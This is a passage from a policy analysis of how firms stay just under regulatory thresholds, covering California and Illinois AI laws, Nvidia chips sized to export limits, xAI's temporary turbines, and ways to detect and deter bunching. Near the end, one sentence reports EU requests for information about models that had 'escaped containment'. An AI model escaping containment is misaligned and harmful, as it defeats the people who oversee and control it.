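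Splitting a business between corporations with the same owner, as Japanese firms did under the value-added tax, doesn't work here because the corporations' revenues are added together. To get below the threshold, the owners would have to give up control of the company that earns most of the money, which is a large sacrifice to avoid a framework and an audit. If a real group has a structure like the 45 percent example, it is more likely because an investor wanted a stake and the founders wouldn't sell a majority.

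### What counts as control

Neither the California act nor the Illinois act defines "control". Federal securities rules define "affiliate" in almost the same words as these acts, and they define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through shares, contracts or any other means. A court could adopt that definition but wouldn't have to.

On that reading, a 45 percent stake could give the product company control if hundreds of small shareholders who rarely vote held the other 55 percent, because the company would win nearly every vote. Rights to appoint directors can matter more than shares. An investor with 10 percent of the shares and the right to choose three of five directors would probably have control, while one with a single seat and a veto over selling the company probably wouldn't.

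It is harder to judge whether a contract gives one company control over another. Under an exclusive licence, the product company might be the model company's only customer and could ruin it by not renewing. That dependence alone may not amount to control, since a supermarket doesn't control every farm that would fail without it. The argument for control would be stronger if the licence let the product company decide which models the model company trains or when it releases them.

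An investor may pay for its stake partly in cloud credits, which the laboratory can spend only on the investor's computers. Credits alone look like another form of payment, even if they make it hard for the laboratory to switch providers. Giving the investor a right to approve each training run would look much more like control.

The affiliate rule can also cover companies with very little revenue. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests it may cover major investors. A laboratory with $5 million in revenue would be a large developer if a cloud company with $100 billion in revenue controlled it. If the cloud company held a minority stake without control, none of its revenue would count.

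Illinois may reach further than California because its definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". The state could argue that a model company and a product company that plan their releases together are a single developer, even if neither controls the other. California's SB 53 has no equivalent wording.

The Illinois ownership statement could help regulators find affiliates. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or did in the previous five years. But only large developers have to file, so a developer that puts its revenue at $90 million doesn't have to reveal that a much larger company owns 45 percent of it.

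### Last year's revenue

Because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a fast-growing company can be far above $500 million before it counts as large. Suppose a developer has revenue of $300 million in 2027 and $1.5 billion in 2028. Its status throughout 2028 depends on its 2027 revenue, so it becomes a large developer only on January 1, 2029. In Illinois, the audit duty would start 90 days after that.

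SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue so that developers know at the start of January whether they count as large developers. If the current year counted, a developer releasing a model in March couldn't know whether it would end the year at $490 million or $510 million. The law also requires the state agency that reviews its definitions to consider whether developers can know their status before they train or release a model. Because of the lag, a company whose revenue falls below the threshold remains a large developer for another year.

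A company that would finish the year at $505 million could delay $6 million of invoices until January to stay below $500 million and remain exempt for another year. This soon becomes impractical to repeat, because if the company was growing by 50 percent a year, it would have to delay more than $260 million of revenue the next time. Turning customers away is expensive even once. If each extra dollar of sales brings in 50 cents of profit, a company that stops at $500 million instead of $520 million gives up $10 million.

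The wording of SB 53 is also unclear about when two companies must be affiliates for their revenues to count together. If the group in the example sold the product company in December, the model company could argue in January that it no longer had an affiliate with $530 million in revenue. The state could answer that the two were affiliates when the product company earned that money.

### Why legislators chose revenue

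When SB 53 reached a committee of the California Assembly in July 2025, it had a compute threshold but no revenue test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The final version raised this to $500 million but gave developers below it some duties. The committee's analysis of the later text describes these as a high-level transparency report for developers that reach only the compute threshold. Among developers that reach the compute threshold, one with $300 million in revenue therefore has lighter duties than under the July amendment, while one with $50 million has heavier duties.

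The California Legislature wrote in its findings that the law should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This wording treats small companies and companies behind the frontier as the same group. They often are, but a new laboratory with expert staff and rich investors can be small and still close to the frontier. The Legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law.

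A revenue test doesn't reliably exempt universities, because a large research university can take in well over $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospital patients. California's compute threshold protects universities better, since reaching it would cost about $100 million at the earlier compute price. According to Morrison Foerster, New York's law instead exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, along with the Empire AI consortium, while California's SB 53 has no such exemption.

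### Laboratories with little revenue

A new laboratory can raise a billion dollars from investors and spend much of it on training before it has anything to sell. Investment isn't revenue, so under the current tests such a laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one. SB 53's yearly review is meant to keep the definition of a large developer focused on "well-resourced" companies, which by any ordinary standard include a laboratory with a billion dollars in funding.

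Low revenue at a young AI laboratory isn't evidence of avoidance, since the laboratory would have nothing to sell even without a revenue test. Statistics won't help much in finding the laboratories that do keep revenue low to avoid the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that only five to ten companies are at the frontier in the United States, too few for a histogram to show bunching. An investigator would have to look at individual decisions. It would be suspicious if a group gave up formal control of its model company just before the law took effect while the same people continued to run both businesses.

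Low-revenue laboratories may pose more of a problem than one would expect from their sales, because a company with few assets has less to fear from lawsuits, as Kaplow observed of small firms. Even a laboratory that has raised a billion dollars may be unable to pay damages if it has already spent the money on chips.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample rule would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Counting planned spending mostly removes the one-year lag. A spending test also covers laboratories with no sales, as three invented developers with models above 10²⁶ operations show:

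| | New laboratory | Model company from the example | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, including affiliates | $0 | $90 million | $50 billion |
| Spending on training compute | $400 million | $120 million | $110 million |
| All spending on AI research | $1.2 billion | $300 million | $200 million |
| Over the $500 million revenue line? | No | No | Yes |
| Over New York's original spending line? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
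| Over the $1 billion sample line? | Yes | No | No |

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that training compute is becoming a worse guide to danger. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a smaller model called o1-mini. They think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold, although it outperformed many frontier models at coding. They also ask what should happen when a developer uses a covered model to help design a more efficient kind of model, then trains one below the threshold. Legislators could choose an answer, but they would have to keep it up to date, along with many other technical definitions.

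A law could apply to models with dangerous abilities instead, but that would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about the risks.

Other dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a training method, fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its security, or run dozens of small models together as one powerful system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, doesn't change after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it once. A company-level rule also avoids disputes over when an updated model counts as new, since the developer can report at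 regular intervals on everything it is training or using. A proposal in Lawfare for an industry self-regulatory body would also apply to companies, binding all frontier developers to the body's rules.

SB 53 mixes the two approaches. The framework it requires covers company-wide matters such as security and internal governance, but a developer must write one only if it exceeds both the compute and revenue thresholds, so it can stay exempt by remaining below either. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that legislators could instead cover any company that meets one of two conditions. Staying below one threshold would then no longer be enough for an exemption, but the law would cover more companies that pose little risk.

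They raise the objection that a company could spread its research spending over several corporations. They answer that courts already know how to look past such arrangements, for example by holding owners responsible for a shell company's debts or treating related businesses as one employer. They add that with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt in bad faith would be obvious. This is convincing for sham divisions of a single business, but less so for the 45 percent example, because the founders really do control the model company and a court would have no sham to look past.

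Research spending is also easy to relabel. Chinese firms overstated theirs by relabeling other expenses as research to qualify for a tax cut. A $1 billion threshold would instead give companies a reason to understate it, for example by booking research as product maintenance or customer support. The sample rule makes this harder to police because whether an expense counts depends partly on the purpose of the work.

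Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried that their approach would miss dangerous companies. If models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, a law that covered only the biggest spenders would leave out many developers of such models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* raised a similar concern, citing DeepSeek. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the largest developers would still need rules of their own, because new risks are likely to appear there first. They admit they have no very good answer for the other developers, and suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from misuse of AI.

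## What AI companies have been seen to do at numerical limits

The clearest evidence of firms in the AI industry staying just below a regulatory threshold comes from US export rules on chips. Chip makers publish detailed specifications, so anyone can compare a product with the limit. In one case, the manufacturer said it had designed the product to stay within the limit.

### Chips built to export limits

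In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* describes the new legal category the department created for high-performance chips. eeNews Europe reported that the category covered chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second and perform 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The first figure, the *interconnect speed*, matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and slow links leave the chips idle.

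Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI training, had an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the rule's threshold. The rule applied only to chips that reached both this threshold and one for processing performance, so Nvidia had to lower only one of the two. It replaced the A100 for Chinese customers with the A800, which calculates just as fast but exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second. In a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, an Nvidia spokesperson said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", a direct statement of intent of a kind that researchers who study factories rarely get.

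When the US government first restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China in August 2022, the company was expecting $400 million of sales there in a single quarter, according to Fortune (2023).

Nvidia then slowed the newer H100 in the same way. Data Center Dynamics reported that the H800, the version for China, had about half the H100's interconnect speed, or around 300 gigabytes per second. Half of the H100's published speed of 900 would be 450. Nvidia declined to give the exact figure, but both 300 and 450 are below 600.

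In October 2023 the Commerce Department revised the rule to cover Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips. The FPS Review's *U.S. Blocks Export of Even More NVIDIA GPUs to China* lists both among the restricted chips, along with the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. The new rule dropped the interconnect test, so a slow interconnect no longer kept a chip outside it. It used *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main limit was 4,800, the same computing speed as before (600 trillion 8-bit operations per second).

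Data-centre chips also faced lower limits that depended on *performance density*, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The rule covered chips with a total of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a total of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a total of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it met neither condition. For gamers in China, Nvidia made the RTX 4090D, which has 14,592 processing cores instead of the RTX 4090's 16,384.

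| Limit | Product | Product's figure | Distance from the limit | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnect speed of 600 (October 2022) | A100 | 600 | On the limit | Product |
| | A800 | 400 | 33% below | Limit |
| | H800 | 300 to 450 | 25–50% below | Limit |
| Total processing performance of 4,800 (October 2023) | RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 10% above | Product |
| | RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 2% below | Limit |
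| Total processing performance of 2,400 (October 2023) | H20 | 2,368 | 1% below | Limit |
| Total processing performance of 21,000 (January 2026) | H200 | 15,832 | 25% below | Product |
| | AMD MI325X | 20,900 | Less than 1% below | Product |

The A800 is much further from its limit than the H20 or the RTX 4090D, partly because designers can't adjust every quantity finely. The A100 has 12 links of 50 gigabytes per second each, so removing one would have brought the total from 600 to 550, but Nvidia kept only eight, for a total of 400. Nvidia can remove processing cores in much smaller steps. A study that looked only within 5 percent of each limit would find the H20 and the RTX 4090D but miss the A800.

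Nvidia gave the H20 only about 15 percent of the H100's computing performance but faster memory, because the 2023 rule didn't limit memory speed. Memory speed largely determines how quickly a chip can generate a chatbot's answers, so the H20 was good at running models, though much worse at training them. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect speed. The government began granting licences a few months later.

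In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips below 21,000 in total processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes per second in memory speed. Officials drew these limits around an existing product. President Trump had already said that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which is well below both. Officials probably did the same in 2022, since that year's limit of 600 was the A100's exact speed. AMD's MI325X is less than half a percent below the 2026 performance limit, but AMD launched it in 2024 and can't have designed it around that rule. Judged only by its specifications, it would look like the most obvious case of bunching in the table.

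### Turbines that count as temporary

AI developers also run large industrial sites. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, uses gas turbines to power its data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. Its opponents say it needed air permits before it switched them on.

xAI began installing turbines at its first Memphis site in June 2024 and applied for a permit for 15 of them in January 2025. These dates come from SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the opponents. In April 2025 its aerial photographs showed 35 turbines. The mayor said that only 15 were running, but thermal images later that month showed more than 30 in operation.

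In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue xAI. The company then removed 20 turbines, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, and the county health department approved the other 15 in July. The department also accepted that companies could run temporary turbines without a permit. Opponents appealed, but in December the local air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot.

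By then xAI was running turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. It started with 18 in August 2025 (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*) and had 46 by May 2026 and 69 by the end of July. None had an air permit. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality had told xAI it didn't need one because the turbines were on trailers and would each run for less than 12 months.

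Neither condition limits how much the turbines pollute. The NAACP's complaint estimates that 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. That is 17 times the usual 100-ton threshold for a major source. If xAI had stayed below the threshold by limiting running hours, as the furniture factory did, it could have run all 27 turbines for only about 515 hours a year, or three weeks. A data centre needs power day and night, so the exemption for temporary equipment was much more useful than a limit on hours.

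The 12-month limit also applies to each turbine rather than to the site. Because xAI kept adding turbines, the newest ones don't have to stop until July 14, 2027. The site can therefore run on temporary turbines for nearly two years even if almost every turbine stops on time. In an order of July 30, 2026, Mississippi also let 13 turbines run past the 12-month limit, three of them by up to five months, because supply problems had delayed xAI's permanent turbines.

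Federal emission standards set a different time limit, 24 months. Under EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), a turbine that stays in place longer than that counts as never having been temporary. An operator can't extend the period by replacing it with another temporary turbine.

xAI argues that turbines on trailers are mobile and so don't need the permits that stationary sources need. Opponents reply that each one weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two semi-trailers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Justice Department sided with xAI in June 2026 and asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit. It said that the Pentagon relied on AI tools and that Mississippi, which was responsible for permits, had decided that xAI didn't need one.

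Judge Debra Brown refused the government's request on October 19. On October 30 she rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, ruling that the turbines aren't "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. The ruling undermines xAI's main defence, but Brown had not yet decided whether the company broke the law or ruled on a request to shut the turbines down in the meantime. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reports that the government asked for permission to appeal on November 30.

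EPA could still change the rules in xAI's favour. Its January 2026 standards include an exemption for portable turbines, but nobody can use it until EPA adopts separate emission standards for those turbines, according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa*. Collins and Boudreau (2026) report in *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* that EPA's air chief confirmed in March that the agency was considering treating large generators at data centres as mobile. According to the law firm Clark Hill, classifying turbines as mobile would exempt them from the permits that new stationary sources need before construction.

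xAI seems to have wanted to start quickly more than to stay exempt forever. It applied for permits at both sites, and in March 2026 Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines at Southaven, less than two months after the application. The company says it is removing the mobile turbines as it brings a permitted 1.2-gigawatt plant into operation. But permits for new major sources require the best available pollution controls, as the complaint by the NAACP (2026) points out. If the NAACP is right that xAI needed a permit from the start, the people of Southaven have gone without that protection since August 2025.

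### Backup generators with limited hours

Data centres powered by the grid can stay below the major-source threshold more easily. They keep diesel generators for power cuts and can become synthetic minor sources by accepting a limit on the generators' running hours.

Suppose a site has 60 generators that each release 30 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour. Running them all year would release about 7,900 tons, but a limit of 100 hours per generator lowers the site's potential to emit to 90 tons. If the owner runs each one for only 20 hours a year to test it, the site emits 18 tons with or without the limit.

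The Sierra Club, an environmental group, found 10,500 diesel generators at data centres in Northern Virginia, according to CleanTechnica's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026). Amazon's minor-source permits there allow its generators to emit 4,200 tons of nitrogen oxides, about as much as a mid-sized coal plant. If each site had to stay below 100 tons, Amazon would need at least 43 sites to reach that total, and none would be a major source.

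If Amazon's generators released a fifth of the permitted amount, as Ozaltun and colleagues found for plants near the threshold, the total would be about 840 tons. Generators that run only for tests could release even less in a normal year. But hundreds of them might run at once during a long power cut, and a yearly limit doesn't prevent that.

The current dispute is mostly about whether neighbours hear about such permits in time to object. According to S&P Global, Ohio's environmental regulator supports EPA's July 2026 proposal on public participation because it would let the state tailor the process for minor sources. Community groups in Georgia are challenging permits for data centres in Covington. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPA Proposal Threatens Public Notice for Some Data Center Air Permits* quotes a former EPA official warning that some states might have to abolish public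 notice because their laws forbid them to be stricter than the federal government.

### Models near the compute lines

No model developer seems to have said publicly that it sized a training run to stay under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer's statement that a model is below a threshold would be weak evidence of bunching, since most models are far below both thresholds for unrelated reasons. The remaining option is to check public data for a cluster of models just below either threshold.

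Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps the most comprehensive public dataset of notable models, with estimates of training compute for many of them. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), about 30 publicly available models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025, and 2 had exceeded 10²⁶. The first model in the dataset above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025 (Epoch AI, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

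The dataset includes 70 notable base models from 2023 but has compute figures for only 44 of them. It leaves out models that developers never revealed and is less complete for smaller models. Of at least 324 models likely to be above 10²³ FLOP, Epoch AI considered only 156 notable. For its projections, Epoch AI also counted DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. This method could miss a developer that crossed a compute threshold during later training, which the AI laws include in the total.

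Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed each compute threshold, using data from 2017 to 2023, before the EU's duties began. The forecast therefore roughly approximates what would happen without those duties. They mention that regulation might discourage companies from releasing models above a threshold, so a large shortfall against the forecast could be a sign of avoidance. But their 90 percent range for models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 runs from 103 to 306, which is too wide to tell from the total whether a dozen developers had stayed below the threshold.

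Counting only the models near a threshold is a weak test for bunching, because there are so few of them. Suppose researchers expect 12 models between half the European threshold and the threshold itself. If developers choose their models' sizes independently, chance alone would typically move the count by about 3.5, the square root of 12. To keep false alarms below 5 percent, researchers would have to find at least 19 models in that range before calling it a surplus. If the rule had added four models, the count would reach 19 only about a quarter of the time.

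Twelve may also be too high for a threshold near the frontier. Kumar and Manning expect only 14 to 16 new models a year in the whole range from a tenth of the size of the largest training run upward. The models also aren't fully independent, since one company may apply the same policy to several of them.

McCrary's density test, which compares the two sides of a threshold, has the same problem. If 12 models lie close to the threshold and each is equally likely to be on either side, at least 9 will be below it about 7 percent of the time.

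Errors in compute estimates also make bunching harder to detect. Suppose nine out of ten estimates fall within a factor of two of the true value, and that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. Most estimates for a run of 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then fall between 0.45 and 1.8 × 10²⁵. If ten developers planned runs of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and all cut them to 0.9 × 10²⁵ to avoid the duties, about six would appear below the 10²⁵ threshold. About four would have appeared there by mistake without the cuts, so ten cases of avoidance would add only about two models to the count.

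A developer may also reduce its training compute for reasons unrelated to the law. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. OpenAI seems to have gained more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it would have from another very large initial training run, and smaller models are cheaper to run. A US compute threshold is unlikely to explain the reduction, because none was in force when OpenAI released either model. Both models were probably well above the European threshold.

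### The records a regulator would need

Developers know their own compute much more accurately than outsiders do, so a regulator could begin by collecting their figures. It would need figures for runs below the threshold as well as above it, perhaps for every run above 10²⁴ FLOP, including those for unreleased models. The EU's duty to notify doesn't cover runs below 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can request documents about smaller models, but developers don't send them automatically.

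Developers should report the computation used for initial training, synthetic data and reinforcement learning separately, along with anything they left out of the total, such as discarded branches. If a cluster below the threshold disappeared once the regulator added the excluded operations, developers would have been adjusting what they counted rather than training smaller models. Records from companies that rent out computing power would help catch false reports.

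Better figures wouldn't increase the number of models, though. The table shows how large a surplus must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, again with false alarms below 5 percent.

| Models expected just below the line | Typical variation by chance | Count needed | Surplus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.5 | 19 | 58% |
| 50 | 7.1 | 63 | 26% |
| 100 | 10 | 118 | 18% |

A regulator would probably learn more by following individual training runs. It could compare the compute planned before training with the final total, and ask for dated documents explaining any change. Suppose 10 of 15 runs planned just above the threshold ended up smaller than planned, compared with 3 of 15 runs planned at two or three times the threshold. Chance would produce a gap that large in that direction only about 1 percent of the time, so 30 runs could be enough to detect such a difference.

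Developers that expected this check could plan for 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the start. The regulator would then need to see the larger designs they had considered and their forecasts of each one's performance. Plans from before the rule existed would also help, because nobody had a reason to write them with a regulator in mind.

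## Rules that make a cutoff harder to stay under

Better records help a regulator detect bunching. Lawmakers can also write rules that make staying under a threshold harder or less worthwhile. The table shows how eight rule designs affect the four ways of staying under it.

| Design | Doing less | Splitting | Changing the count | Misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count capacity instead of actual quantity | Harder | Open | Harder | Harder |
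| Add up related sites or firms | Open | Mostly closed | Open | Open |
| Average over several years, or wait | Closed for short dips | Open | Closed for shifts between years | Open |
| Raise duties in steps | Saves less | Saves less | Saves less | Saves less |
| Light reporting below the line | Open | Easier to spot | Easier to spot | Easier to spot |
| Lower the line | Only for smaller firms | Needs more pieces | Needs a bigger change | Needs a bigger lie |
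| Designate case by case | Less reliable | Less reliable | Less reliable | Open |
| General duty with no cutoff | No line | No line | No line | No line |

### Capacity, related firms and several years

Basing a cutoff on capacity stops plants from getting under it with temporary cuts, because a plant can run fewer hours for one year but can't easily replace its boilers every year. An inspector can also check a tank's size more easily than the highest level it reached last year. US air permits take this approach by counting a plant's potential to emit, which is the most it could emit at full capacity. This also covers plants that never use their full capacity. Permit limits can exempt those plants, but they again allow a plant to lower the counted figure without changing anything else.

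President Biden's 2023 order briefly applied a capacity threshold to AI. Besides setting a threshold for models, it required companies to report any computing cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster performs about 3 × 10²⁷ operations a year, enough for 30 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. With a capacity threshold, nobody has to decide whether a discarded branch of a training run counts. But a company could have stayed under the order's threshold by moving half of its chips to a second data centre. A capacity threshold can also cover companies that mostly use their chips to run models for customers rather than train them.

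*Aggregation rules* add related pieces together, as the rules for connected ammonia tanks and affiliated AI companies do. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines for its separate rules on high-risk AI systems similarly treat several systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person. An employer couldn't escape the rules by using one tool to score job applicants and another to turn the scores into a shortlist. Officials and companies have to spend time deciding which pieces are related.

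The evidence that aggregation (counting related companies as one) discourages firms from splitting to stay under a cutoff is indirect. Japanese firms often split under a tax that let each new corporation qualify as small. In France, where related companies can be counted together, splitting isn't noticeably more common near the 50-employee threshold. The comparison is weak because the two thresholds involve different duties, but the difference is in the expected direction.

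Averaging revenue over several years makes it harder for a company to stay under a threshold by moving invoices from one year to the next. A company that delays $6 million of sales from December to January lowers its three-year average by only $2 million, and the delayed sales still count in the next average. The drawback is that fast-growing companies come under the law later. A company with revenue of $100 million, $300 million and $900 million in successive years averages $433 million, still below a $500 million threshold.

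Waiting periods such as France's five-year rule delay coverage even more. Pistillo and colleagues cite research that training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, the largest training run grows at least a thousandfold in five years, so a wait that long is a poor fit for AI.

Delaying a firm's exit from regulation is more useful against bunching. The duties start as soon as the firm crosses the threshold but end only after it has stayed below for several years, so it gains nothing by dropping below for one year. EPA's former "once in, always in" policy for toxic air pollution was the extreme version. Covered plants stayed covered even if their emissions later fell below the threshold, which gave them less reason to cut their pollution permanently.

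### Smaller steps and light reporting

Replacing one large duty with several small ones reduces the reward for staying under each cutoff. In the earlier example, plants face a $200,000 duty at 100 tons, and there are 40 plants at every size. If four duties of $50,000 a year each started at 100, 120, 140 and 160 tons instead, the largest plants would still pay $200,000 in total.

| | One duty | Four smaller duties |
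|---|---|---|
| Largest cut worth making | 14 tons | 7 tons |
| Plants that shrink | 560 | 1,120 |
| Total tons cut | 4,200 | 4,480 |
| Yearly cost of shrinking | $40.6 million | $22.4 million |

The steps nearly halve the cost of shrinking because the last few tons a plant cuts are the most expensive. But twice as many plants shrink, so counting plants just below the lines would make it look as if the reform had made things worse. In practice the increase would be smaller, because small plants usually outnumber large ones. The main drawback is that most plants between 114 and 159 tons now have lighter duties than before. Some duties, such as preparing an emergency plan, also can't be divided between steps, because a partial plan isn't much use.

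AI laws already have some tiers based on training compute, such as the EU's thresholds at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Pistillo and colleagues describe a 2024 US proposal that would have required registration and benchmark tests for models trained with less compute. Developers of models trained with more compute would have needed a safety plan and a permit before training.

A light reporting duty for firms just under the line gives the regulator figures from both sides, though it doesn't stop firms shrinking to stay under. The duty needs a threshold of its own, but a cheap form causes little bunching there. If reporting costs a plant $2,000 a year, the plant would cut one ton at a cost of $1,000 to avoid it, but not two tons at a cost of $4,000. For AI, the number of forms could be a bigger problem. Pistillo and colleagues note that only two models exceeded 10²³ FLOP in 2017, while more than 200 did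 by the time they wrote, and regulators would have to read what each developer sent.

### Lowering the line for lead

The best-documented case of a lowered threshold comes from the US Toxics Release Inventory. Until 2001, the inventory's usual thresholds of 25,000 and 10,000 pounds a year applied to lead. In 1999, EPA proposed a threshold of 10 pounds for lead and expected about 15,000 more reports a year, a 13 percent increase for the whole inventory. The final rule (EPA 2001) set the threshold at 100 pounds but kept the old ones for lead in stainless steel, brass and bronze.

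The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, objected that the rule would impose substantial costs on thousands of them. Plants with fewer than ten full-time employees remained exempt (EPA 2018), so a plant could still avoid reporting by staying below ten.

EPA published the rule in January 2001 and applied it to lead used from January 1 of that year, according to *Lead and TRI Reporting*, NMFRC's guide for metal finishers. A plant that used lead steadily therefore had little time to get under the new threshold. Giving so little notice is an effective way to prevent bunching in the first year, though some firms will consider it unfair.

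With thousands more facilities reporting, total reported releases of lead rose from 374 million to 443 million pounds. EPA attributed the increase to the new threshold, not to more pollution. If that is right, 69 million pounds, about 16 percent of the new total, would have gone unreported under the old thresholds. Lowering the threshold by a factor of 100 or more added many plants but not much of the lead, although a small release can still matter to people living near the plant.

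Comparing years also became harder. EPA's *2001 Toxics Release Inventory Public Data Release* (2018) records that seven more industries started reporting in 1998, and that EPA lowered the thresholds for several other persistent chemicals in 2000. Anyone measuring a trend with the inventory has to leave out the data that these changes added partway through.

Bennear, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Information Disclosure*, examined releases at the newly covered plants. They expected that having to report lead for the first time would make managers pay attention to it and cut releases. Instead, lead releases at the newly covered plants often rose relative to those at plants that had already been reporting lead, even with outliers removed. Releases of lead and mercury also rose relative to those of other chemicals that the same plants had reported before. The comparison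 between plants showed no significant effect for mercury, whose threshold had fallen to 10 pounds.

These results are from preliminary slides and don't show that reporting caused the increase. The comparison between plants assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, but a plant that uses 200 pounds of lead may have little in common with a smelter. A plant that cut its use below 100 pounds would have stopped reporting, so the data may leave out the plants that improved most. Bennear and colleagues add that the inventory may have had its main effect when it began, before there were any data for comparison.

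The lower threshold made it much harder for plants to avoid reporting by slightly reducing their lead use. A plant that used 9,900 pounds in 2000 would have had to cut its use by 99 percent to remain exempt. Some plants may now keep their use at 99 pounds, but nobody can count them because the inventory doesn't collect figures below the threshold.

### Designating models below the European line

Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk. The Commission can base this decision on the model's impact as well as its capabilities, and can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete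 risk at EU level.

The criteria listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission can also estimate compute from the cost, duration or energy use of training, which helps if a developer's own count looks too low. The remaining criteria cover benchmark results, autonomy and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This is another threshold, but a developer would have to turn away customers to stay under it.

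According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a systemic-risk designation after six months. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

The Commission doesn't seem to have designated any model below the threshold. In November 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* described its first enforcement work, including requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment, but mentioned no designations. This is weak evidence because the article wasn't a complete list of decisions. The panel is also new, with members appointed only in June 2026.

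The power could discourage bunching even if the Commission rarely uses it. At the compute price used earlier, duties costing $1 million would lead developers to shrink runs planned at up to 48 percent above the line. If developers expect a 50 percent chance of designation even if they stay under, shrinking a run saves them only $500,000 on average, and they would do it only for runs planned at up to about 33 percent above the line. Developers below the line don't have to notify the Commission, so the threat is weaker if it doesn't know which models to examine. Designation also makes the law less predictable for developers that weren't trying to avoid it.

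A general duty, like the one in the Clean Air Act for extremely hazardous substances, removes the cutoff entirely. Negligence law could do the same for AI. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts might treat a model's training compute as one sign that its developer should have foreseen a harm, even where no law sets a compute threshold. But a general duty leaves firms less certain about what they have to do, and lawsuits do little to deter companies with few assets.

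### Testing what a model can do

The main alternative to a compute threshold is a *capability trigger*, which applies duties to any model that can do something dangerous, such as help a non-expert make a biological weapon. A distilled model trained with half the European compute limit would be covered if it had the dangerous ability, so its developer would gain nothing by leaving discarded branches out of its compute total.

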